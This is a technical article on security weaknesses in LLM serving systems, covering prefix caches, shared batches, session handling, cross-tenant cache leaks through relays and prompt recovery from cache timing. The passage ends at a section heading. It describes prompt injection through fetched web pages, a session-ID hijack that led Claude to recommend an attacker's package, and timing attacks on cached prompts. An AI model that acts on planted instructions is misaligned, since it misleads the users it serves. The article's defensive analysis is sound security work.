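# Inference-time infrastructure as an attack surface in deployed LLM systems

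## How an LLM serving system works and what it keeps between requests

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The serving system that runs it for paying customers includes a front end that checks API keys, a load balancer that spreads requests over many machines, and an *inference engine*, which runs the model on accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. Accelerators are expensive, so much of the engineering goes into getting more work out of each one. Much of the gain comes from keeping data from one request so that later ones can reuse it, and from running many customers' requests through the model at the same time.

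Both methods put unrelated users' data side by side. A *tenant* is a customer or account that shares a serving system with others it has no reason to trust, and a *trust domain* is a group of users or processes that may share state with one another. If a system shares state more widely than its trust domains warrant, one tenant may be able to learn what another has sent, or alter or delay what another receives. This can happen even if the model has no flaws, because the fault is in the system that serves it.

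### The path of one request

Suppose a user uploads a long contract to a chat application and asks about one clause. The application sends a prompt containing its own standing instructions (the system prompt), the contract, any earlier turns and the new question. The prompt first reaches the *gateway*, which sits in front of the engines and handles authentication, API keys, quotas and forwarding.

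Some deployments place a *semantic cache* in front of the model. If a new question looks similar enough to an old one, the cache returns the earlier answer and the model doesn't run. *Cache Me, Catch You*, a study of caches in serving software by Wu, Ying and colleagues, lists Google, Microsoft Azure, AWS and Alibaba Cloud among the companies that implement or recommend semantic caches. If the contract question has no match in the cache, a *router* chooses which engine instance will handle the request.

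Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the remaining steps in that engine's code as of August 2025. An API server converts the prompt into token IDs and attaches a request ID, an arrival time and the sampling settings. It scores each engine's load as four times the number of waiting requests plus the number of running ones, then sends the request over a socket to the engine with the lowest score. There, one thread decodes the request and queues it for the main thread, which adds it to the scheduler's waiting requests.

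Once the scheduler has room for the request, the model works in two phases. In *prefill* it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply. In *decode* it produces the rest, one token per step, until it generates an end marker or reaches a length limit or a stop phrase. Each token travels through a second queue and socket to the API server, and a streaming API sends it to the client immediately. Some engines also use speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens with little computation and has the main model check them together, so the reply arrives in clumps.

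The client can time the response as it arrives. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) splits the delay into the *time to first token* (TTFT), which mostly reflects queueing and prefill, and the gaps between later tokens, which mostly reflect decode. Anything that shortens prefill therefore shortens the TTFT, and the largest reduction comes from reusing work stored from an earlier request.

### The KV cache and its size

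In each layer of the model, every token gets three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens up to and including it, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $K$ and $V$ stack the keys and values so far, and $d$ is the length of each vector. A token attends only to what came before it, so its key and value don't change as later tokens are added. The engine can therefore compute them once and store them in the *KV cache*. Without this cache, the engine would have to process the entire conversation again for every new token.

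It is big. The number of bytes per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and the KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values that each layer keeps. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is a small open model and a convenient example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it 32 layers and 8 KV heads. Each head has 128 dimensions and each number takes 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format:

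$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB per token}$$

A conversation of 100,000 tokens, which might be about as long as a thick contract with its annexes, needs 13.1 GB of cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) uses the same formula and gets 0.13 MB per token for this architecture. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) reports a full cache of 8.59 GB at 64K tokens, which matches the formula's result to every digit given.

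The model's weights, 8 billion numbers of 2 bytes each, take about 16 GB, so one long conversation needs nearly as much memory as the model. An 80 GB accelerator has space for the weights and fewer than five such conversations. The Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, so text grows roughly 33,000-fold when the engine turns it into KV cache. Larger models need more memory per token. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of KV-cache management, put a 70-billion-parameter Llama-type model at about 320 KiB per token, and a hundred concurrent requests of 32K tokens each at close to 1 TiB. Newer architectures store less per token (Singh's table has DeepSeek-V2, which stores a compressed vector, at 0.07 MB), but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

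Suppose an application has a system prompt of 2,000 tokens and 500 conversations open at once on the 8B model. If each conversation holds its own copy of the system prompt's keys and values, the copies take 131 GB, compared with 262 MB for one shared copy.

Sharing saves computation too. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so prefilling the 100,000-token contract takes at least 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 would need 1.6 seconds at the peak rate Singh quotes, 989.5 trillion operations per second. It would take longer in practice, because chips run below their peak and attention adds work that grows with the square of the length. If the user asks a second question about the same contract, an engine that kept the tensors can skip nearly all of this computation.

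### Blocks, chained hashes and the prefix cache

Early serving systems reserved one contiguous stretch of memory for each request, large enough for the longest reply it might produce. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the KV-cache memory in the systems tested held token data. Their solution, which became vLLM, adapts paging from operating systems. The engine divides KV-cache memory into blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens (16 by default in vLLM, or 2 MiB for the 8B model) and gives a request a new block only when its last one is full. A *block table* for each request lists, in order, the physical blocks that hold its tokens, and these blocks can be anywhere in memory.

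When a server represents each request as a list of KV-cache blocks, two requests can list the same block. This makes a *prefix cache* possible, a store that reuses blocks when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. The match must start at the first token because a token's key and value depend on every token before it. The phrase "the tenant shall" therefore has different tensors in two contracts whose openings differ, and reusing one contract's tensors for the other would give wrong results.

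The engine needs a quick way to check that two prompts agree from the very first token, and vLLM does it with a chain of hashes. (A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint.) vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the project's design document, builds the key of each block from three components:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ \text{tokens in block } i,\ \text{extras})$$

Because $h_{i-1}$ covers everything up to block $i-1$, two blocks have the same key only if they and everything before them match, barring accidental or engineered collisions. The extras include the hash of any image in the prompt, the ID of any add-on weights in use, and an optional *cache salt*, a value mixed into cache keys so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. The salt is added only to the first block, but every later key depends on it through the chain.

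When a request arrives, the engine hashes its prompt block by block and looks for the longest run of matching cached blocks. It can reuse only full blocks. In the document's example, blocks hold 4 tokens and a new 14-token prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier one, so the engine reuses two blocks (8 tokens) and recomputes the other 6 tokens. SGLang does this with a radix tree, a branching index of stored token sequences, instead of hashes.

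The most important part of the design for security is that the engine does not erase a request's blocks when the request ends. It marks them as free and adds them to the end of a queue with their contents and hashes intact, and any later request with a matching prefix can reuse them. A block loses its hash, and so its place in the cache, only when it reaches the head of the queue and the engine needs the memory for something else. There is no timer, so a block may stay in the cache for a long time on a quiet server. The engine also caches each block that fills up with generated tokens as the model writes its answer.

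The retention times stated by commercial services range from about five minutes to 24 hours, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026).

Operators have little performance reason to turn any of this off. In the benchmarks that vLLM published with its V1 engine, prefix caching reduced throughput by less than 1% even when no request hit the cache, and improved performance several times over when hits were frequent. The project turned it on by default. But a request that hits the cache is answered faster than one that misses, so anyone who can time a reply may learn that somebody sent the same text before. Commercial APIs limit this leak by confining each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. However, many end users often share a single account, and Sun and Xiao give relays, resellers and applications as examples.

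### Strangers in one batch

Decode uses an accelerator inefficiently. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read every weight of the model from memory, but it does very little arithmetic with each. Singh calculates that an H100 would need to perform about 295 operations per byte read to keep its arithmetic units busy, and that decoding for a single user performs only one. Decoding for many users together is more efficient because the chip can read the weights once for all of them.

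Simple batching collects a group of requests and runs it until the last has finished, so short replies wait for long ones. *Continuous batching* lets requests join and leave the running batch at every step of the model. Each step has a token budget. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the scheduler first takes all pending decodes, which normally need one token each, then fills the remaining budget with prefills, splitting a prompt into chunks if it does not fit. Sun and Xiao read the code and documentation of ten engines and found default budgets from 768 tokens per step (DeepSpeed-FastGen) to 16,384 (the upper end for vLLM, which sets its budget according to available memory). All ten admit waiting requests in order of arrival by default.

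With a budget of 2,048 tokens per step and 48 other replies in progress, each step has 2,000 tokens left for the contract, so its prefill takes 50 steps, and requests that arrive just after it have to wait. vLLM has a setting that caps how much of a step one long prompt may take. If the prefix cache already holds the contract, the server skips nearly all of those steps and the requests behind it start sooner, so one tenant's cached text changes the timing of another tenant's reply.

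Gordic describes how, within a step, the engine flattens all the sequences in the batch and joins them into one long "super sequence", which goes through the model in a single pass. During that pass, only position indices and attention masks, which block attention between certain tokens, separate one user's tokens from another's. They ensure that each user's tokens attend only to that user's own.

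Memory can also run out in the middle of a reply, because the length of a reply isn't known in advance. vLLM then takes the blocks away from a lower-priority request and recomputes them later, so that request is delayed by the growth of other requests.

### Several engines, and what stays behind

A busy service runs many copies of an engine, each with its own pool of blocks. Li and colleagues point out that each copy recomputes prefixes that other copies already hold, unless the copies share an outside cache or sit behind a cache-aware router. *Cache-aware routing* sends a request to the copy that probably has its prefix. The router needs some record of which prefixes went where, so a component that otherwise only counts requests now holds data derived from prompts. Cache-aware routing can also conflict with load balancing, because the copy with the right prefix may have the longest queue.

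A serving system can instead move the KV cache to the machine handling the request. Engines can copy cache blocks to host memory, disk, or a store that other machines read from. In disaggregated serving, where prefill and decode run on different machines, the KV cache crosses the network for every request. Li and colleagues classify the systems they survey by where the cache is stored, how long it lasts, who owns it, and what transports it. They note that designs that use remote or reusable KV state tend not to specify how tenants are isolated from each other.

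After the reply about the contract has reached the user, then, quite a lot remains:

| Place | What it holds afterwards | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Account details, quota counters, usage and billing records | Operator's policy |
| Application | The conversation, if the application stores histories | Operator's or user's choice |
| Semantic cache | The question in numerical form and the complete answer | Until the cache evicts it |
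| Router | Load figures; with cache-aware routing, a record of prefixes and their location | Varies by router |
| Engine, accelerator memory | KV blocks of prompt and reply, with their hashes | Until the engine needs the memory |
| Engine, multimodal cache | Preprocessed images or audio | Until the cache evicts it |
| Host memory, disk or shared store | Copies of KV blocks | The store's own policy |

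### How far this resembles a web server

Many engineers would see little new in that table, because web servers also have sessions, caches and load balancers, and people have been attacking and defending those for decades. F5, which sells load balancers and application security, describes an inference server in its post *Inference* (2025) as "a literal application server" that happens to run a model. This is partly true, since an engine has an HTTP front end, a request parser and a login, all of which fail in familiar ways. Timing attacks on shared caches are not new either. Sun and Xiao call it "classical" to infer another party's work from the timing of one's own queued requests.

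The prefix cache is less like a shared web cache in what it contains. A shared web cache mostly holds responses that the operator chose to publish at an address, and HTTP provides a standard label for keeping private responses out. The prefix cache stores state derived from whatever users typed or uploaded, and by default it stores all of it. vLLM's nearest equivalent to the private label is the cache salt, which has no effect unless someone sets it. The prefix cache also sits in a different place, in a pool of accelerator memory where one engine manages everyone's blocks. Kwon and colleagues compare their design to an operating system, with blocks as memory pages and requests as processes. But an operating system has the processor's help in keeping processes out of each other's pages, while vLLM depends on its own block tables being correct to keep requests apart.

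Cost per request is another difference, though more one of degree. Li and colleagues work through a 70B model that takes a prompt of 128K tokens and writes 32K more. Each decode step reads the whole cache so far, so a prompt of $S$ tokens and a reply of $T$ tokens mean reading

$$TS + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

cached positions in all, which here comes to about 1.4 to 1.6 petabytes of memory traffic. By the same formula a prompt of 100 tokens with a reply of 100 causes about 4.9 GB, some 300,000 times less. The gap in real running cost is narrower, because each decode step also reads the model's weights however short the conversation is. Still, counting steps alone gives 32,768 against 100.

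Web applications also have requests that take a lot of computation, such as reports on a large database, but the developer usually knows which pages trigger them and can limit each one. An LLM service receives light and heavy requests at the same address and in the same format, and the length of each reply depends on what the model generates from the text it is given. Requests per minute are therefore a poor measure of load, which is why rate limits on these services also count tokens.

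In a shared batch, a single computation processes many tenants' tokens, and all of them wait for it to finish. Web servers have no close counterpart. Web requests also compete for a processor, but each runs separately, and the operating system can pause and resume it. In a shared batch, a mistake in the indices would mix two people's text inside the model, and no operating-system boundary would prevent it.

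The components of a serving system also exchange data over internal links. Ordinary web back ends do this too, but their messages are mostly short records of text and numbers. In Gordic's account, the vLLM API server packs a request into a program object and sends it over a socket to the engine, which decodes it. The same channel carries control commands, such as one to abort a request. Rebuilding program objects from received bytes has caused serious security holes in conventional application servers for years, and the same risk applies here. Other links carry KV tensors, 13 GB of them for the contract, and any check on that traffic adds to the user's wait.

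Treating an LLM serving system like a web server works well for parsers, gateways and message formats, and operators who ignore the lessons of web-server security will repeat known mistakes. The comparison is a poor guide to shared tensors and shared batches, where information leaks because the optimisation works as designed, so patching a parser will not stop the leak.

### What there is to protect, and from whom

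Security engineers usually sort harms into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each needs some adjustment here.

*Confidentiality* means that nobody outside a tenant's trust domain learns the tenant's text or anything derived from it. The fact that someone sent a text is also confidential. For example, a competitor that already has a draft contract learns something if it can confirm that the contract passed through the service this morning. Sun and Xiao define confidentiality precisely by comparing two cases. In one, a tenant sends a secret text; in the other, it sends an equally long text that it shares with nobody. The system is confidential if everything other tenants can observe, including the arrival time of every token, has the same probability distribution in both cases. The operator also has secrets, such as its system prompt and sometimes the model's weights.

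*Integrity* means that each reply comes only from the requester's own prompt, the intended model and the operator's settings. Two correct replies to the same prompt may differ, because replies usually involve random sampling. A false entry in a shared cache can affect every user whose request matches it, and Wu and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind. Integrity also requires protecting the machines, because an attacker who can run code on an engine can alter any answer it gives.

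*Availability* means that replies arrive soon enough to be useful and at a cost the operator can afford. An attacker can send enough resource-intensive requests to harm availability without crashing anything.

What an attacker can do depends largely on their access to the system. An ordinary API customer has the least access, so a successful attack from that position is the most worrying. Sun and Xiao assume an attacker who has a few normal accounts, stays within the rate limits and sees only their own traffic: the time and content of each piece of output, usage figures, status codes and bills. Yan and Zhang's attacker can also replay prompts, send them in carefully timed groups and push old entries out of the cache with unrelated requests. Neither attacker can read another user's prompt or access tensors, but both can know the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Wu and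 colleagues note that providers do not generally treat the tokenizer as secret.

Someone can supply part of a prompt without having an account. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches documents and pastes them into the prompt before the model runs. Whoever wrote a fetched web page, e-mail or shared file therefore controls part of another user's request, usually without seeing the reply. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that uses such a pipeline to plant entries in a semantic cache.

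The network observer sits between the client and the gateway, for example at an internet provider or on the same wireless network. Encryption hides the text, but the observer can still see when packets pass and how large they are, and a streamed reply consists of many small packets.

An attacker on the cluster network is inside the data centre's perimeter, perhaps through another compromised machine or a badly configured firewall. Gordic's example of a two-machine deployment assumes that both machines can reach a common address and port, which other machines on that network may also be able to reach. The attacker can send messages to components whose developers expected traffic only from other components, and these messages do not go through the gateway's checks on keys and quotas.

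The publisher of a model file can attack a service without having access to it. Operators download weights, tokenizers and configuration files from public repositories, and the engine loads them before it serves its first request. Some file formats store program objects along with the weights, and loading such a file can run code the publisher put in it, with the engine's permissions.

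## Sessions and shared context

Suppose the user who uploaded the contract comes back the next morning and asks, "And what about the termination clause?" The model has no record of the earlier conversation, so some component has to find it and insert it before the new question. That component may fetch a conversation without checking whether the user is authorized to see it, or it may fetch the right data and send it to the wrong person.

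### Where a conversation can live

In the simplest arrangement, the client keeps the conversation history. OpenAI documents this as managing state manually. The application stores the earlier messages and resends them all with each new question. Because the server holds no history, a request needs only a valid API key, and nobody can fetch another user's history from the server. But the server treats whatever text it receives as the conversation and can't verify that it is genuine. The client sends the assistant's earlier replies along with the user's messages, and could include replies that the model never wrote.

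One exception is that OpenAI returns some of its models' intermediate reasoning in encrypted form for the client to send back on the next turn. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, OpenAI encrypts these items per organisation and rejects them if they are sent back with another organisation's API key.

The provider can also store the conversation. In OpenAI's Responses API, the client continues a conversation by sending the identifier of the last reply with the new question. OpenAI also offers conversation objects with a durable identifier that works across sessions and devices. It keeps individual responses for 30 days unless the client turns storage off, but that limit doesn't apply to conversation objects or anything in them. Even when the provider stores the conversation, the customer pays for all the earlier input tokens again on every turn, so ten questions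 about the 100,000-token contract are billed as more than a million input tokens before any discount for caching.

Here the request carries an API key and an identifier, but neither identifies the person asking. Applications commonly use one key to call the provider for all their users. According to Microsoft's *Building Secure, Multi-User AI Workflows with the Responses API*, an undated community post, anyone with a response ID can by default fetch that response, with no built-in identity check.

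Long-term memory carries information from one conversation into later ones. The application saves notes about the user, or whole exchanges, in a database, then looks up whatever seems relevant and adds it to the new prompt. The filter in the application's database query determines which records it is allowed to use. A post on a personal blog, tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure*, describes a common set-up in which all tenants share one instance of Redis, a fast in-memory store, and the application puts the tenant's ID at the start of every key. Redis itself doesn't distinguish tenants, so if one line of code omits the ID, nothing else in that set-up stops the application from reading another tenant's data.

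Finally, a router can send a user back to the machine that answered last time, where the KV cache may still be. Microsoft's Azure gateway can do this with a cookie. LiteLLM can use a hash of the API key or a session ID, and keeps the choice for an hour by default. The cookie or session ID only helps select the machine. A cached block can still be reused only if the prefix matches (and the cache salt, if the operator has set one), so someone who presented another user's session ID might reach the right machine but wouldn't receive the conversation.

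### A reply that reaches the wrong person

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to redis-py, the open-source library its Python servers used to connect to Redis. OpenAI kept user information in Redis to avoid querying its main database for every request.

Opening a new connection for every lookup would be slow, so the library kept a shared pool. A request borrowed a connection, sent its query, read the answer and returned the connection to the pool. Take two users, Ana and Ben:

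1. Ana opens her account page. The server borrows a connection and sends a query for Ana's record.
2. The server cancels Ana's request before the answer arrives, for example because she closed the tab. The connection goes back to the pool, although Redis still owes an answer on it.
3. Redis sends Ana's record, and it sits on the connection unread.
4. Ben opens his account page. The server borrows the same connection, sends a query for Ben's record, and reads the first answer waiting there, which is Ana's.

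The library treated the next answer on a connection as the reply to the latest query, which was wrong after a cancellation at the wrong moment. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type, and Ben would have got a server error. When the type matched, the server accepted Ana's record as a valid answer and showed it to him. The bug occurred only when a cancellation fell within a short interval. OpenAI says a change it made to its server at 1 a.m. that Monday caused a spike in cancellations.

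Besides chat titles, some users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. For 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window, other users may have been able to see their name, e-mail address, payment address, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their credit card. Some subscription confirmation e-mails went to the wrong people. OpenAI believes that the number of people whose data somebody actually saw was "extremely low".

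OpenAI sent the Redis maintainers a patch for the library and added a check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The check would also catch misdeliveries with other causes, because it doesn't depend on every connection being in the right state. The fault didn't involve a language model, and an online shop with the same library and the same pattern of cancellations could have leaked its customers' records in the same way.

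A flaw published in February 2026 has much the same structure, but is in software specific to AI. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. Docker's *CVE-2026-25536* reproduces the advisory for the protocol's official TypeScript library. A server built with this library keeps a table of which connection is waiting for which message number. Clients number their messages with a simple counter, so the numbers are unique only within one client's session, and two clients will soon both have a message 3. If the developer has used one connection-handling object for both clients, the server treats the numbers as unique across them and can send one client's answer to the other. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the severity 7.1 out of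 10.

The same kind of mistake can occur at login. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed that when one optional login method was on, its gateway cached each user's identity under only the first 20 characters of their login token. Those characters come from a header that many tokens share, so an attacker could forge a token that matched another user's entry and inherit that user's session. LiteLLM now uses a hash of the whole token. The login method is off by default, so most deployments were not exposed.

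### Session identifiers that someone else can know

ChatGPT's misdelivery was an accident, and Ben couldn't have chosen to receive Ana's record. If session identifiers are predictable, an attacker can choose.

JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes an attack on oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP support to a C++ web framework. In the affected transport, a client opens a long-lived connection and the server gives it a session ID. The client then sends its requests separately, each with that ID, and the server uses the ID to choose which client's long-lived connection to return the answer on.

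oatpp-mcp used the memory address of the session object as the ID. Two live objects can't have the same address, so the IDs never clash at any one moment. But programs reuse memory. When a session ends, the next one may get the same address, and so the same ID. Someone who held that ID earlier now knows another client's.

The attacker can send a request in the victim's name and have the server deliver the answer to the victim. The attacker can't read the victim's answers, because they all go to the victim's connection. JFrog tested this with a Claude client and a server that recommends Python packages. The user asked for an image-processing package. The attacker's request made the server return a different one, and Claude presented that package to the user and dropped the genuine answer. JFrog calls this *prompt hijacking*. The model worked normally throughout and could not detect that the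 answer it received was to someone else's request.

Many clients check that an incoming answer carries the number of a request they have made, but JFrog notes that simple counters are easy to guess. JFrog shows a single demonstration and gives no success rate. Its formal advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates the flaw 6.8, or medium. The attack works only if the server uses this transport and the attacker can reach it over the network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation in an assessment reproduced by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. The assessment dates from the day of publication, so it is weak evidence about what happened later.

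JFrog's main recommendation is to generate session IDs with a cryptographically secure random generator and at least 128 bits of randomness. With 128 bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find a particular one.

A random ID is hard to guess, but its randomness gives no protection once the ID leaks through a log file, a browser history or a forwarded link, or once a search engine lists the address that contains it. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that these conversations had appeared in Google search results. Google's crawler doesn't log in to people's accounts, so anyone with the link could presumably open the conversations.

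### One token sequence, many authors

Even if every identifier is secure and every reply goes to the right person, the prompt itself doesn't isolate text from different sources. Before the model runs, the application joins the system prompt, retrieved documents, tool results and messages from one or more users into one token sequence. The attention masks that keep tenants apart in a shared batch don't separate authors within one request, and the attention formula has no term for who wrote a token or who may read it.

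Applications mark the parts of the context with special tokens that show where a system message ends and a user message begins, and developers train models to give system messages more weight. But these markers are also tokens in the sequence. They influence the model's behaviour without restricting what it can read, whereas a file permission stops a program from opening the file.

When several people share a conversation, the model can reveal to one person information that only another is allowed to see. Suppose three colleagues use one assistant in a chat channel, and only Ana may open the salary spreadsheet. She asks a question about it, and the application pastes the relevant rows into the context. When Ben then asks for a summary of the discussion, the model's input includes the salaries. An instruction in the system prompt not to reveal them may well work most of the time, but a reliable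 access check has to happen before the rows enter a conversation that Ben can query.

Text that an attacker has planted uses the same lack of boundaries in the other direction. Suppose the assistant fetches a web page in turn 2 of a conversation, and the page contains a sentence addressed to the model, telling it to recommend a certain supplier. The result of the fetch becomes part of the history. If the application resends the full history, or the provider rebuilds it from an identifier, the model processes that sentence again on every later turn. In a conversation of $n$ turns, text that arrives in turn $k$ goes through the model

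$$n - k + 1$$

times, so in a 20-turn conversation the model reads the planted sentence 19 times. The attacker wrote it once and needs no further access. If the model ignores it in turn 2, it may still act on it in turn 11, when the user finally asks about suppliers.

JFrog's package test shows the first half of this process. False text from a tool reached the model, and the model passed it on as an answer. JFrog demonstrated the effect on only one reply, but the wrong package name was then in the conversation, and a client that resends its history would send it again with the next question.

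Starting a new conversation gets rid of the planted text, unless the application has long-term memory. Some applications let the model decide what to save. If it saves "the user prefers supplier X", the note will enter later conversations that never touched the web page, where it looks like something the user said. Deleting the original page or conversation doesn't delete the note. Summaries have a similar effect within a single long conversation. When the history outgrows the context window, the application may replace older turns with a summary, which can preserve the planted claim in the model's own words without its source.

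### Many people behind one account

Confining caches and stored conversations to one account doesn't protect the people who share that account from each other. A relay, for example, forwards its customers' requests to model providers and may put thousands of strangers behind one set of credentials. The provider treats them as one customer, so a rule that restricts state to one account lets all of them use that state.

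In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether customers of the same LLM gateway share prompt caches. By default, none of the five open-source gateways they ran, including LiteLLM, selected the provider credential based on which customer sent the request. They then set up two test customers on one credential. The first sent a long random text, the second sent the same text, the first repeated it, and the second sent something unrelated. They did not need to measure response times, because providers report how many input tokens came from the cache. With OpenAI as the provider, the cached token counts for the four requests were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 in all five gateways.

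The second number shows the leak, because the second customer got a cache hit on a text that only the first had sent. The first customer's repeat shows that the cache was working, and the final zero rules out a provider that reports hits for everything. Anthropic's models showed the same pattern. When the researchers gave each customer a separate provider account through two of the gateways, the second number fell to zero and the first customer's repeat still hit the cache.

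They also tested OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, with accounts they controlled. On one route, all five trials with OpenRouter's own credentials produced a cache hit across accounts, and none of five did when each account used its own provider key. Although using separate keys changes several things at once, including capacity and scheduling, the results rule out the provider sharing one cache among all its customers, since the hits would then have continued. Across 28 widely used models, 12 had at least one route that leaked, and these carried 33.7% of the token volume in the sample. Eleven were inconclusive and four untested, so the true share could be higher.

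A hit doesn't reveal who sent the text, and the attacker must already have the text. Recovering unknown text is harder. On one production route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight words of a text without reading it from the victim's side, but each word was one of four candidates they had fixed in advance, so they recovered 16 bits in total.

Giving each customer a separate provider account would fix this, but a relay can't get enough of them. OpenAI sets the boundary at the organisation and doesn't sell additional organisations through self-service. On Anthropic's direct API, the boundary is the workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, and each organisation can have at most 100. A relay with 1,000 customers and 100 workspaces has to put an average of ten customers in each, however it configures its software. Adding credentials to a pool can make the problem worse, because three of the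 five gateways choose a new credential for every request, so over time one customer's prompts end up in the cache of every credential in the pool.

Researchers have measured this problem only in caches. The response identifiers that Microsoft's post discusses have the same weakness, but the risk is greater because a stranger with the right identifier would get the text itself.

### Defences and what they leave open

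A server can bind conversation IDs to users by recording who created each conversation and checking that the requester is the same user. By default, LiteLLM encrypts the user's ID into each response ID and refuses requests from anyone else. It also refuses IDs it didn't issue, since it can't check who owns them. Microsoft's post proposes a similar check in the gateway and recommends taking the user's identity from the login token in production, because a client can put any value in an ordinary request header.

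These ownership checks depend on the login, so the login-cache flaw in LiteLLM would have let an attacker log in as the victim and pass them. LiteLLM also exempts administrators' keys from its checks, and an operator can turn the checks off. The gateway identifies users by their keys, so if an application uses a single LiteLLM key for all its customers, the gateway again treats them as one user.

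Some systems have no login, so they can't bind a session to a user. A survey by Intruder, a company that sells security scanning, found self-hosted chatbots open to anyone on the internet, including one that exposed a user's full conversation history. Intruder, whose survey was published in The Hacker News, also sent a one-word prompt to more than 5,200 servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models, and 31% responded without requiring credentials. Ollama doesn't itself store messages, so that percentage measures missing logins, not leaked conversations.

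**Expiry.** A stolen identifier is useless once its conversation no longer exists, and JFrog's recommendations include session timeouts. But users will only accept timeouts above a certain length, and a timeout doesn't stop an attacker who acts before it expires. OpenAI's 30-day default also doesn't cover conversation objects, which an application would naturally use for long-running work. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete any memory notes that the application derived from it.

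A database can keep each trust domain's memory separate without relying on every query to include the right filter. PostgreSQL, for example, can attach a rule to a table so that a session sees only its own tenant's rows. A post on tianpan.co recommends this, but notes that such rules have had flaws, including CVE-2024-10976. It suggests testing the separation by saving a distinctive fact as one tenant, then logging in as another and trying to retrieve it over several turns, since leaks often occur when an agent assembles its context from stored data. Many teams test only that a tenant can read its own data, which would succeed even in a system with no separation.

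Keeping users' data separate doesn't protect against planted text, though, because a malicious note in Ana's own memory is already stored under the correct user.

To defend against planted text, an application can attach provenance labels that record where each piece of context came from, and store them outside the prompt. Ordinary code can then enforce rules, such as never saving a memory from a turn that included a web page unless the user confirms it. A label inside the prompt ("the following text is untrusted") is weaker because the model has to interpret it like any other text. The model's own output is harder to label. If a reply draws on both a web page and the user's files, a cautious rule gives it the label of the less trusted source. After a few turns with web access, nearly everything in the conversation is untrusted, and the user has to confirm so many actions that the confirmations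 offer little protection. A looser rule lets planted text lose its label as soon as the model paraphrases it.

When many people share one account, only the relay or application knows who they are. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that providers accept an isolation key from the relay or application and use it to separate cached state. Sun and colleagues add that the customer's identity must be preserved at every step on the way to the provider. In one of their tests, which used two relays in sequence, the inner relay replaced the outer relay's customer label with its own, and the leak returned. In another, one adapter derived a separate label for each customer, while a second adapter in the same gateway forwarded a shared label.

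In their model, sharing the public opening of each prompt and separating only what follows raised costs by just 1.7% to 2.5%. At one provider, changing an existing request field separated two customers' caches under a single account in all five trials. But the provider doesn't document that field as an access control, so a relay that relies on it has no guarantee that the separation will continue.

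## Recovering other users' prompts from cache timing

The researchers who tested gateways for shared prompt caches could identify cache hits from the providers' token counts. An attacker without these counts can measure the time to first token (TTFT) instead, because when unrelated users share a cache, TTFT depends partly on what other people have sent.

### Why a fast reply gives something away

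Suppose a competitor has obtained a draft of the contract and wants to know whether the other side is reviewing it with the same AI application.

1. A lawyer uploads the contract. The engine computes its keys and values, and leaves the blocks in memory after the reply ends.
2. The competitor uploads the draft from another account, and the request reaches the same engine.
3. If the operator has set no cache salt, the hashes of the draft's blocks match the lawyer's.
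4. The engine reuses the lawyer's blocks and skips nearly all of the prefill.
5. The reply starts much earlier than it would for an unfamiliar text of the same length. The competitor concludes that someone sent this contract recently.

Sharing cache blocks between customers can compromise privacy, even though it doesn't make anyone's answer wrong. The answers stay correct because identical tokens produce identical tensors whoever sends them.

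The time difference grows with the amount of matching text. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 needs at least 0.045 ms to prefill one token, and about 0.00035 ms to load that token's keys and values from the cache. At those rates, a 100,000-token contract takes at least 4.5 seconds to prefill but about 35 ms to load, a difference anyone would notice. For a single token, the difference is about 0.045 ms, which ordinary network variation can easily hide.

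### Confirming a text and reconstructing one

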